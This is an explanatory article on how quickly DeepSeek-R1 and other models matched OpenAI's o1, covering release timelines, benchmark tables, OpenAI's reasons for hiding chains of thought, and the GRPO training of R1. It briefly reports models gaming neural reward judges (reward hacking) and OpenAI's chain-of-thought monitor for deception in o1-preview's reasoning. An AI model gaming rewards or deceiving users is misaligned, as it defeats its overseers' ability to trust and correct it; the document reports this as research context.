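# How quickly OpenAI's o1 was matched by DeepSeek-R1 and other open models, and what that says about secret methods

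## What OpenAI announced in September 2024 and what it kept back

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced o1, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. o1 scored far above OpenAI's earlier models on problems in mathematics, science and programming, but OpenAI kept its training method secret. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, a model with comparable scores, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published an account of its training. The episode bears on how far secrecy can help an AI developer keep its lead.

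### Some terms

A language model is a program that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by having the program predict the next word over an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and a model that has only been pretrained is a base model. Given "17 × 24 =", a base model continues with likely text, which may be the correct answer, 408, or a plausible wrong number such as 418.

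A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and 340 + 68 is 408. Each step is easier to get right than the whole product in one go. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Suppose a model writes sixteen attempts at 17 × 24, and five of them end in 408. A short program compares the last number of each attempt with the known answer and gives those five a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make text like those five attempts more likely. Nobody has to grade the steps or write a worked solution. A reward that a program can compute is called a rule-based reward. It suits arithmetic, contest mathematics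 and programming (where software tests check the code) much better than essay writing.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, even if the data and code stay private. Anyone with an open-weight model can ask it to compute 17 × 24 a million times and read all of its working, while users of a closed model see only what the developer chooses to display.

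### The announcement

OpenAI published three documents on the day of the announcement: a research post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024); a product post, *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (2024); and a safety report, the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024). It released two models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. The full o1 model, which had the best scores, was still in development and not yet available to customers.

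OpenAI featured the AIME most prominently. This is a fifteen-question contest for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, and every answer is a whole number, so it can be marked automatically. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time. The table gives OpenAI's own figures for the AIME and three other tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH (competition math problems) and Codeforces (programming contests).

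| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview (on sale) | o1 (in development) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MATH, one attempt | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

In the product post, OpenAI gave figures of 13% for GPT-4o and 83% for the new model. These match the majority-vote row, though OpenAI did not mention the voting there. The text of the research post gives GPT-4o 12%, which matches neither row of its own table. The highest figure, 93%, came from generating 1,000 attempts at each problem and using a second trained model to score and choose among them. The model that subscribers could try that afternoon, o1-preview, solved 44.6% of the problems at the first attempt.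 That is well short of 83% but nearly five times GPT-4o's rate, and outsiders with access could test it themselves.

o1-preview's gains over GPT-4o were uneven. Human raters preferred it by a wide margin on data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some language tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new 'o1' model thinks longer to give smarter answers* reports that Noam Brown, one of o1's developers, admitted that o1-preview sometimes failed even at tic-tac-toe.

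Two small plots in the research post were perhaps more important than any single score. Both show accuracy on the AIME, with one attempt per problem, rising with compute, the amount of calculation used. One plot varies the compute used for reinforcement learning during training. The other varies the compute used to answer, which OpenAI calls test-time compute and which increases when a model writes a longer chain of thought. The horizontal axis in both is logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor. Accuracy keeps rising, but each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last.

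Until then, developers had improved their models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text, which had become very expensive. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, Brown said "We're no longer bottlenecked by pretraining" because developers could now also use more compute when a model answers. OpenAI added that the limits on scaling the new approach differ substantially from those on pretraining, but it did not say what the new limits were.

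### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI named the general method, a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that taught o1 to use its chain of thought, and called the training process highly data-efficient. It also said that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one was failing. Interviewers learned little more. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the host asked how o1 worked, even in general terms, and Akkaya replied that OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to be able to think. Brown said that thinking longer helps with problems, such as a Sudoku, where a correct solution is hard to produce but easy to recognise. That fits well with a checkable reward, but he was defining reasoning, not describing o1's training.

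OpenAI also published a handful of complete traces from o1-preview. GAIR, a research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, analysed eight of them in *What does O1's Thought Look Like?* and measured their length in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The shortest, on a safety question, has 510 tokens, and the longest, on a mathematics problem, has 18,751. The eight total about 41,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book.

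One of them shows what the new behaviour looked like. The user supplies a line of cipher that decodes to "Think step by step" and asks what a second line means. GPT-4o splits the second line into its words and asks for more rules. The working of o1-preview, which OpenAI also printed in the Swedish edition of its post, *Lära sig resonera med LLM:er* (2024), runs to 8,915 tokens. The model first counts letters and finds that each coded word is twice as long as its solution. After several wrong guesses about pairs of letters, it tries averaging their positions in the alphabet. The letters *o* and *y* are the 15th and 25th, which average to 20, and the 20th letter is *T*. The rule holds for the other pairs. Near the end the model miscounts the last word as 22 letters and cannot make the pairs fit. It lists the letters one by one, finds 20 and finishes the message, which is that there are three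 R's in "strawberry". GAIR counted 13 uses of "Wait" and 21 of "Alternatively" in this one trace.

These samples show what the trained model produced but not how OpenAI trained it, and 41,000 tokens is very little text to train another model on.

OpenAI also sold access to the models. Subscribers to the paid Plus and Team versions of ChatGPT could use them from the first day, with a limit of 30 o1-preview messages a week, which OpenAI raised to 50 five days later. Access through the API, which lets other companies' software call a model, was open only to accounts that had already spent at least $1,000 (Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens, four times the price of GPT-4o by The Decoder's figures.

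OpenAI hid the chain of thought from customers but billed them for it as output tokens. Willison reported that OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 of these hidden tokens for a suitable prompt, which would cost about $1.50 at the launch price. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary of the reasoning.

### What OpenAI withheld

Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in how they turn rewards into changes to the weights, and OpenAI did not say which one it had used or what it had altered. It also did not describe the reward. The announcement is consistent with a rule-based check of the final answer, a second network that scores each step of the working, or a mixture of the two. The closest thing to a clue in the research post is a learned scoring function, which OpenAI used to choose among finished attempts on the AIME and in a programming olympiad entry. OpenAI did not say whether it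 had used anything similar in training.

OpenAI's system card lists broad classes of pretraining data: public web text and open-source datasets, including reasoning data and scientific literature; paywalled and specialist archives obtained through partnerships; and datasets built in-house. OpenAI did not say which problems it used for reinforcement learning, how many there were or where they came from. It also gave no compute figures for training or for the points on its two curves, so readers could see that more compute helped but not how much o1 had needed.

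OpenAI also withheld the raw reasoning traces that o1 wrote when answering users. A competitor can look for an undisclosed algorithm by guessing and running experiments until something works. With the traces, it could have trained a model directly on o1's outputs, a practice known as distillation, without understanding the algorithm behind them. Millions of traces would also have shown competitors the behaviour to aim for.

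### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI explained only its decision to hide the reasoning traces, in a section of the research post headed "Hiding the Chains of Thought". Its main argument was about safety. If the chain of thought is faithful and legible, the developer can "read the mind" of the model, for instance to look for signs that it is manipulating a user. For this to work, the model must be free to write its reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI said "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". The resulting text may be unsuitable for customers, and OpenAI did not want to show it to them directly. It listed the factors it had weighed as "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring", and conceded that the decision had disadvantages.

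OpenAI's interest in monitoring was more than a pretext, since it had already built a crude monitor, a GPT-4o model instructed to look for deception in o1-preview's reasoning and answers. The monitor flagged about 0.8% of roughly 100,000 responses. But OpenAI could have monitored the reasoning and still shown it to users. The safety argument for hiding it also depends on the premise that unfiltered reasoning is unfit for customers to see, while the commercial reason does not.

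OpenAI's post listed "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding the raw chain of thought but did not explain it. Willison took this the same day to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to train on its reasoning work. He was unhappy with the decision because he could no longer see how a model had handled his prompts. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the decision had not been contentious, and compared it with the decision not to share the weights of a leading model. In early 2025, after R1 had been released showing its full reasoning, OpenAI's chief product officer Kevin Weil wrote that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation". *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) quotes him and reports that OpenAI then gave users fuller summaries but kept the raw text hidden.

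OpenAI also had money at stake. Fortune (2024) reported at the launch that the company was looking to raise billions of dollars, and that Anthropic and Google were promoting the reasoning skills of their own models.

### The question

Willison also wrote on launch day that he expected other laboratories, including developers of open-weight models, to start replicating some of these results. They did so within months, even though OpenAI had withheld the algorithm, the reward, the data, the compute and nearly all the traces. How they did it matters for any algorithmic secret, meaning an unpublished method that gives its owner an advantage. Explaining it requires distinguishing matching a model's scores from reproducing its method, because a follower can match the scores with a method of its own.

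There are four main explanations for how quickly other developers matched o1. One is that the method was too simple to stay secret, so any group with a good base model and a supply of checkable problems would soon have found it. Another is that OpenAI's announcement gave the method away by telling competitors which of many possible directions worked. Some writers argue that the number of chips a developer has decides who leads, whatever methods its rivals know. Others credit the followers' skilled teams, which had done the groundwork before o1 appeared and needed only a short time to finish.

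## Who matched o1, and how long it took

Five other companies released reasoning models within six months of OpenAI's announcement: DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China, and Google and Anthropic in the United States. It is harder to say how long they took to match o1, because OpenAI released o1 in stages and had already announced its successor when R1 appeared. The table counts days from 12 September 2024.

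| Date | Days | Model | Developer | What outsiders got that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 0 | o1-preview and o1-mini | OpenAI | Paid access; scores of the full o1 |
| 20 November 2024 | 69 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | Free use on a website |
| 27 November 2024 | 76 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | Open weights |
| 5 December 2024 | 84 | o1 (full version) | OpenAI | Paid access |
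| December 2024, shortly before o3 | under 99 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | Access, closed weights |
| 20 December 2024 | 99 | o3 | OpenAI | Scores only |
| 20 January 2025 | 130 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Open weights and a technical paper |
| 20 January 2025 | 130 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | Closed weights |
| 24 February 2025 | 165 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Access, closed weights |

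The first model to follow o1-preview was also a preview. DeepSeek (2024) claimed "o1-preview-level performance" for R1-Lite-Preview on the AIME and MATH. It also published a plot of the model's AIME score rising with the length of its reasoning, as OpenAI had done ten weeks earlier. Visitors to DeepSeek's website could send the model 50 messages a day, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, and, unlike OpenAI's customers, could read its reasoning. The model was not open, though DeepSeek promised open models later. R1-Lite-Preview was also smaller than R1 and had a different base model, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, so it was not simply an early copy of R1.

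Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview a week later. The model card, Qwen's *QwQ 32B Preview* (2024), gives only the month, but Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, described the model on 27 November as "clearly inspired by OpenAI's work on reasoning in o1". According to *Why Chinese AI has stunned the world* (2025), Alibaba was the first company to publish a reasoning model under an open licence, and the two Chinese releases had cut the American lead to "a matter of weeks". That is a fair estimate for o1-preview, but OpenAI had already published much higher scores for the full o1, and nobody had claimed to match those by the end of November.

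OpenAI then released the full o1 on 5 December, in a livestream that opened twelve days of product announcements (VentureBeat, 2024). The same day, it introduced ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month subscription whose main attraction was a version of o1 that thinks longer to give more reliable answers (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*). Developers got access to a slightly different version of o1 on the ninth day of announcements (OpenAI, *12 days*).

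Release dates also depend on when companies choose to ship. Google and Anthropic were both already promoting their models' reasoning skills when o1 came out, yet Google took less than 99 days and Anthropic took 165. We can't tell from the release date whether Anthropic had a working model well before February and held it back, or started later.

### R1 against o1, test by test

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 with "performance on par with OpenAI-o1". Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the supporting figures in the technical paper *DeepSeek-R1*. They took o1's scores from official reports instead of testing it themselves, because its API was hard to reach from mainland China.

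Their comparison uses the version of o1 that OpenAI gave developers on 17 December. OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) describes it as a "new post-trained version" of the model in ChatGPT, meaning that OpenAI had changed the later stages of its training. It solved 79.2% of AIME problems at the first attempt, against 74.4% for the o1 announced in September, so R1 had to match a higher mathematics score than the one OpenAI announced in September.

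The table also includes DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model from December 2024. It shares R1's base model but does not reason at length before answering. All figures except the Codeforces ratings are percentages.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | o1 (17 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
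| LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 91.6 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA (little-known facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 scores higher than o1 on five of the ten tests. (*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* gives five of eleven because it counts the Codeforces rating and percentile separately.) V3 had already beaten o1 on DROP and was within about three points of it on MMLU, so R1's parity on those tests is weak evidence that DeepSeek had caught up in reasoning. The best evidence comes from the tests on which o1 was far ahead of V3. R1 closed all or nearly all of a very large gap on the AIME, Codeforces and LiveCodeBench,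 and about three quarters of the gap on GPQA Diamond.

R1 and o1 scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October and which does not use long reasoning, scored 50.8%, so o1 had no advantage over ordinary models for R1 to match. On SimpleQA, which tests little-known facts, o1 beat R1 by almost 17 points. Long reasoning cannot easily recover a fact that a model never learned. GPT-4o also beat R1, scoring 38.2% without long reasoning, so much of the gap probably comes from what the two companies' models learned in pretraining.

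Small differences in the table don't show which model is better. R1 leads o1 on AIME by 0.6 points, but each of the fifteen questions is worth almost seven. OpenAI reported that o1-preview, with one attempt per problem, scored 44.6% in September and 42.0% in December. Codeforces ratings vary more, because developers have to simulate the contests. DeepSeek used ten contests from the site's second division, with test cases that its experts wrote. OpenAI rated o1 at 1,673 in September and at 1,891 when it announced o3, while DeepSeek's table lists the December version at 2,061. Some of that rise may be real improvement, but the 32-point gap between R1 and o1 is much too small to rank them.

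R1 may also have seen the test questions during training. The 2024 AIME took place early that year, and DeepSeek's pretraining data run to July 2024, so the problems and their solutions were already on the web. Guo and colleagues deleted training texts that shared a ten-token run with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. They concede that this filter cannot catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national high-school mathematics olympiad is a better check because it took place after the data end. R1 solved 78.8% of its problems, close to its AIME score, while V3 solved 43.2% and o1-mini 67.6%. There is no figure for the full o1, but R1's result makes it unlikely that memorization explains its mathematics scores.

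There are fewer independent measurements. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, lists o1 at 77% on GPQA Diamond and 62% on Aider Polyglot, so the o1 column is about right for those two. For R1, the early outside evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On 24 January 2025, four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model in the ranking that corrects for length and formatting. Users ask about everything, so the vote mainly tests general helpfulness, and four days is a short time to collect votes. The result is still evidence against the suspicion that DeepSeek had built a model that was only good at exams.

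R1 had clear gaps as a product. It could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and it was weak at producing output in a fixed structure, which other software needs. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek also admitted that R1 trailed the company's own V3 at function calling (asking outside software to carry out a task) and at long conversations. R1 sometimes mixed languages, reasoned at length about easy questions, and did worse when a user included worked examples in the prompt. It took only text, whereas the full o1 could also reason about images. Guo and colleagues attribute R1's modest gains in software engineering to having done little reinforcement learning there, because checking a repair to a large program takes a long time and slows the training.

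DeepSeek's R1 had matched o1 on mathematics and contest programming by 20 January, and had come close on science. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, and its licence let anyone use it commercially or train other models on its outputs.

### Which interval to count

The same record gives very different answers depending on the starting point.

| From | To | Interval |
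|---|---|---|
| First reports of OpenAI's Q* project, November 2023 | R1 | about 14 months |
| o1 announced, 12 September 2024 | R1 | 130 days |
| o1-preview released, 12 September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | 69 days |
| Full o1 on sale, 5 December 2024 | R1 | 46 days |
| o1 for developers, 17 December 2024 | R1 | 34 days |

The 69 days run from OpenAI's preview to DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek's claim covered two mathematics tests. This interval is a good measure of how soon another company could show that it had found something that worked. The shortest interval starts on 17 December, when the version of o1 in DeepSeek's comparison came out. Epoch AI, for example, uses that date for o1.

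The 46- and 34-day intervals make DeepSeek look faster than it was. By 5 December it had known for twelve weeks what the full o1 could score, and its own preview had been online for two weeks. The intervals do matter commercially, because OpenAI had sold the full o1 for only 46 days when customers got an open alternative at a small fraction of the price. The best public figure for the time needed to catch up is 130 days, from when OpenAI published the full o1's AIME score to when another company published a model that beat it.

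OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, 99 days after o1 and 31 days before R1. According to Willison's notes on the presentation, a chart showed o3 scoring 96.7% on the AIME, compared with o1's majority-vote score of 83.3%, and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI also reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, more than 20 points above both o1 and R1. DeepSeek therefore took longer to match o1 than OpenAI took to get from o1 to o3, at least by the dates of their public announcements.

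When OpenAI announced o3, outsiders could not check its scores, though safety researchers could apply for early access. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on 31 January 2025 and o3 itself on 16 April, 86 days after R1. Until then, customers choosing between the two companies' largest reasoning models had only o1 and R1, while OpenAI's own staff had o3. DeepSeek's update of R1 on 28 May 2025, R1-0528, approached o3's performance, according to *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*. That was 159 days after o3's announcement but only 42 after its release. Judging whether followers usually need about this long would require comparing more models.

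### OpenAI's work before the announcement

All the public intervals leave out the time OpenAI spent on the method before September 2024. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, an experimental model rumoured to have shown promising results in mathematics. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was developing new reasoning technology under the code name Strawberry. According to leaked information, Q* and Strawberry were successive names for what became o1.

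If the leaks are right, OpenAI had been working on the project for nearly ten months when it announced o1, and about 14 months passed between the first reports and R1. The 14-month figure isn't comparable to the other lags because it runs from an experiment at OpenAI to a finished product at DeepSeek, and a promising result in mathematics in 2023 could have been a long way from o1. A fair comparison would also have to count DeepSeek's own earlier research.

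A more useful date would be the day OpenAI first had a model as good as the one it announced. The reports do not give that date, but OpenAI's announcement shows that it was before 12 September. OpenAI ran safety tests and had testers attack the models before releasing them. It had also trained o1 further on programming and entered the resulting model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. That model scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile, with ten hours for six problems. All of this required a working o1, so OpenAI probably had one weeks or months before anyone outside could know its scores.

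Like OpenAI, DeepSeek must have had its model for some time before releasing it, because it had to evaluate R1, train six smaller models on its outputs and write the paper. According to *Why Chinese AI has stunned the world*, DeepSeek had also tuned V3, which it published in December, on the output of an R1 model, so some version of R1 was working by then. OpenAI's true lead is shorter because of DeepSeek's delay and longer because of its own. R1's base model was new in December, so R1 is unlikely to have been finished much earlier. OpenAI's unannounced work could have gone on for far longer, so 130 days is more likely to understate its lead than to overstate it.

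## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained

DeepSeek first trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. R1-Zero was very good at mathematics, but its outputs were hard to read. DeepSeek then used those outputs to help build R1, the model it offered to the public, and released the weights of both. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, came out with R1 in January 2025, and a later version adds long appendices on the training data, the settings and the failed experiments. DeepSeek itself measured nearly all the scores in both versions.

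### The base model, the questions and the reward

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model DeepSeek had also used to make V3. It has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. Because a base model only continues text, DeepSeek placed every question inside a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant thinks through the problem and then answers, with markers around each part. DeepSeek left out example solutions and advice to check results or try another approach so that it could see which strategies came from the training itself.

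Every training question had an answer that a program could check.

| Type of question | Number | What the program checked |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, from regional contests to international olympiads | 26,000 | Whether the final answer matched the known one |
| Programming contests | 17,000 | Whether the code passed hidden tests |
| Bugs in real software | 8,000 | Whether the repaired code passed the project's tests |
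| Physics, chemistry, biology and other science, multiple choice | 22,000 | Whether the chosen option was right |
| Logic puzzles | 15,000 | Whether the option or number was right |

In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as inside a box, and earned a reward of 1 if it matched the correct answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. Multiple-choice questions are a weaker check than the other problems, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A second, minor rule rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning between designated markers.

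DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network as the judge. In its experience, a model in training finds ways to score well with such a judge without answering well, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek would also have had to keep retraining the judge.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained.) Shao, Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepSeek, introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

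With GRPO, the model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others in its group. This score is the advantage:

```
Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)
```

G is the number of attempts in the group, rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ is that attempt's advantage. The mean is the average of the group's rewards, and std is their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are.

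Suppose a model makes four attempts at 17 × 24 and only the first ends in 408. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The differences from the mean are 0.75 for the first attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. The squares of these four differences add up to 0.75. Dividing by four gives 0.1875, and the square root of that, about 0.433, is the standard deviation. The first attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the first attempt more likely and the other three less likely. (Some software divides by three instead of four at the second step, which gives 1.5 and −0.5. DeepSeek does not specify which it did, and the choice changes only the scale.)

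A rare success counts for more than a common one. If one attempt in sixteen is right, its advantage is 3.87. If fifteen are right, each of them gets only 0.26, and the single failure gets −3.87. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, the formula divides by a standard deviation of zero. *AgentMath* (2025) avoids this by adding a small constant to the standard deviation, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt. Either way, a group with identical results teaches the model nothing, so GRPO helps only with questions that the model can already solve some of the time.

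The advantage goes into the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

```
J(θ) = average over questions of
       (1/G) Σᵢ { min( ρᵢ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β Dᵢ }

ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)

Dᵢ = π_ref(oᵢ | q) / π_θ(oᵢ | q) − log( π_ref(oᵢ | q) / π_θ(oᵢ | q) ) − 1
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The weights of the model in training |
| q | A question |
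| oᵢ | Attempt number i at that question, as text |
| π_θ | The probability that the current model writes oᵢ when given q |
| π_old | The same probability for the model as it was when it wrote the attempts |
| π_ref | The same probability for a reference model, an earlier copy |
| ρᵢ | How much more or less likely the attempt has become since the model wrote it |
| Σᵢ | The sum over all G attempts |
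| clip | Replaces a ρᵢ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range |
| ε | How far ρᵢ can move before the clipping takes effect |
| Dᵢ | An estimate of how far the current model has drifted from the reference model |
| β | How heavily the drift counts |

The ratio ρᵢ is included because developers usually generate attempts in bulk and then update the weights several times. DeepSeek gives full settings for a parallel run on a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen series. The Qwen model wrote 8,192 attempts at a time, and DeepSeek then made 16 updates using 512 attempts each. From the second update on, the model differed slightly from the one that had written the attempts.

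The clipping keeps any one batch from changing the model too much. For example, suppose ε = 0.2 and the correct attempt in the group of four has become 1.5 times as likely as it was. Without clipping, it would contribute 1.5 × 1.73, or about 2.60. With clipping, it contributes 1.2 × 1.73, or about 2.08, and making it still more likely brings no further gain. If a wrong attempt has become 1.5 times as likely, the formula takes the lower of −0.87 (unclipped) and −0.69 (clipped), so the full penalty applies until training reverses the increase.

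Dᵢ is zero when the current model and the reference model give an attempt the same probability, and positive when they differ. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference model with the latest one, every 400 steps in the Qwen run, so that R1-Zero could move far from its starting point in stages. Later users have found they can do without this term. *AgentMath*, *Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) all omit it, the first two to encourage the model to explore.

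DeepSeek writes the formula for R1 in terms of whole attempts. Shao and colleagues apply it to each token and average over the length of the attempt, but every token in an attempt still gets the same advantage. If a model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the mistake gets as much credit as the correction. It takes many attempts for training to favor the habits that tend to produce right answers.

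### The R1-Zero run

At each training step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts in all. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps in about 198 hours, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. If it drew evenly from the 88,000 questions, each one came up roughly four times.

DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, averaging 16 attempts at each problem. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though the January version of the paper gave 71.0% for the finished model. V3 scored 39.2%. Part of the rise came suddenly at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit on the length of each attempt. On the MATH test, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

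The attempts also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nothing in the reward favoured length. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest a model is reconsidering, such as "however", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek highlighted one case in which an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote that this was an "aha moment", and began the derivation again.

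DeepSeek presents this as behaviour that emerged without anyone programming it, and neither the template nor the reward specified it. But people also write "wait" and "let me check", and the base model was trained on a great deal of human writing, so reinforcement learning may have made an existing behaviour more common instead of creating a new one. The use of "wait" also jumped at about the time DeepSeek raised the length limit, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from the model's own progress.

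An earlier DeepSeek result makes R1-Zero more surprising. In 2024, Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a 7-billion-weight model already trained on worked solutions, and its MATH score rose only from 46.8% to 51.7%. The chance that at least one of many attempts at a problem was right did not improve. Reinforcement learning had made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already solve, and Shao and colleagues doubted that it had improved the model's fundamental abilities. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a far larger base model and replaced the neural judge with an exact check. It also allowed much longer attempts. The 2024 experiment had stopped them at 1,024 tokens, while the Qwen run allowed 32,768.

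R1-Zero was unusable as a product. It mixed languages in its reasoning, often failed to format its answers, and gave only the final answer in its summaries. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its output, while V3 scored 86.1%.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages, again beginning from V3-Base.

DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of good reasoning, which it called cold-start data. By its account, R1-Zero generated the reasoning by answering each question several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct, readable attempts. V3 then tidied these and translated any passages that were not in the language of the question. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a conversational style, a language model used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. This is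 why R1 tends to reason as "I", whereas R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. DeepSeek warns against taking this style as a sign of human-like intelligence, because it mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

The next stage used the same reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, plus a reward for the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the right language. DeepSeek tested this reward separately on a smaller model, which mixed languages more and more when trained without it. When the reward was added, mathematics scores held up but programming scores fell slightly.

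DeepSeek then used this intermediate model to write training data for the next one. It collected many attempts at each question, kept the correct ones, and discarded reasoning that mixed languages or ran on in long paragraphs. For some questions that a simple rule could not mark, V3 compared the attempt with the known answer. Material on writing, translation and general questions brought the total to 804,745 examples, averaging about 5,400 tokens each. Nearly half were mathematics and about a quarter were programming. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on these examples, starting from its original weights. R1 therefore learned from the intermediate model only through the text that model had written, and did not inherit its weights from the earlier reinforcement learning.

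The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning. Rules again scored the mathematics, programming and logic, but 66,000 general questions and 12,000 about harmful requests needed neural reward models, which DeepSeek had avoided for R1-Zero. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The harmlessness model also scored the reasoning, a kind of training that OpenAI had argued against. The safety training lowered R1's score on a Chinese test of little-known facts, because R1 refused to answer some questions. It scored 63.7%, below V3's 68.0%, and DeepSeek estimates that it would have scored over 70% without the safety training.

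DeepSeek reports the effect of each stage on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, by difficulty. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 98.1 | 58.8 | 17.1 |
| After cold-start data | 99.5 | 73.3 | 23.2 |
| After first reinforcement learning | 100 | 81.8 | 30.4 |
| After 800,000 examples | 100 | 81.4 | 33.2 |
| R1, after second reinforcement learning | 100 | 83.5 | 34.4 |

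After training on a few thousand cold-start examples, the model was well ahead of R1-Zero, which had made 5.3 million attempts. This is less surprising given that R1-Zero had supplied the reasoning in those examples. The first round of reinforcement learning then brought the largest gain on the hard problems. The last two stages, which DeepSeek had designed mainly for other purposes, added little on this test.

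A comparison of R1-Zero with the finished R1 shows what the four stages achieved overall. All figures except the Codeforces ratings are percentages.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Chinese national olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
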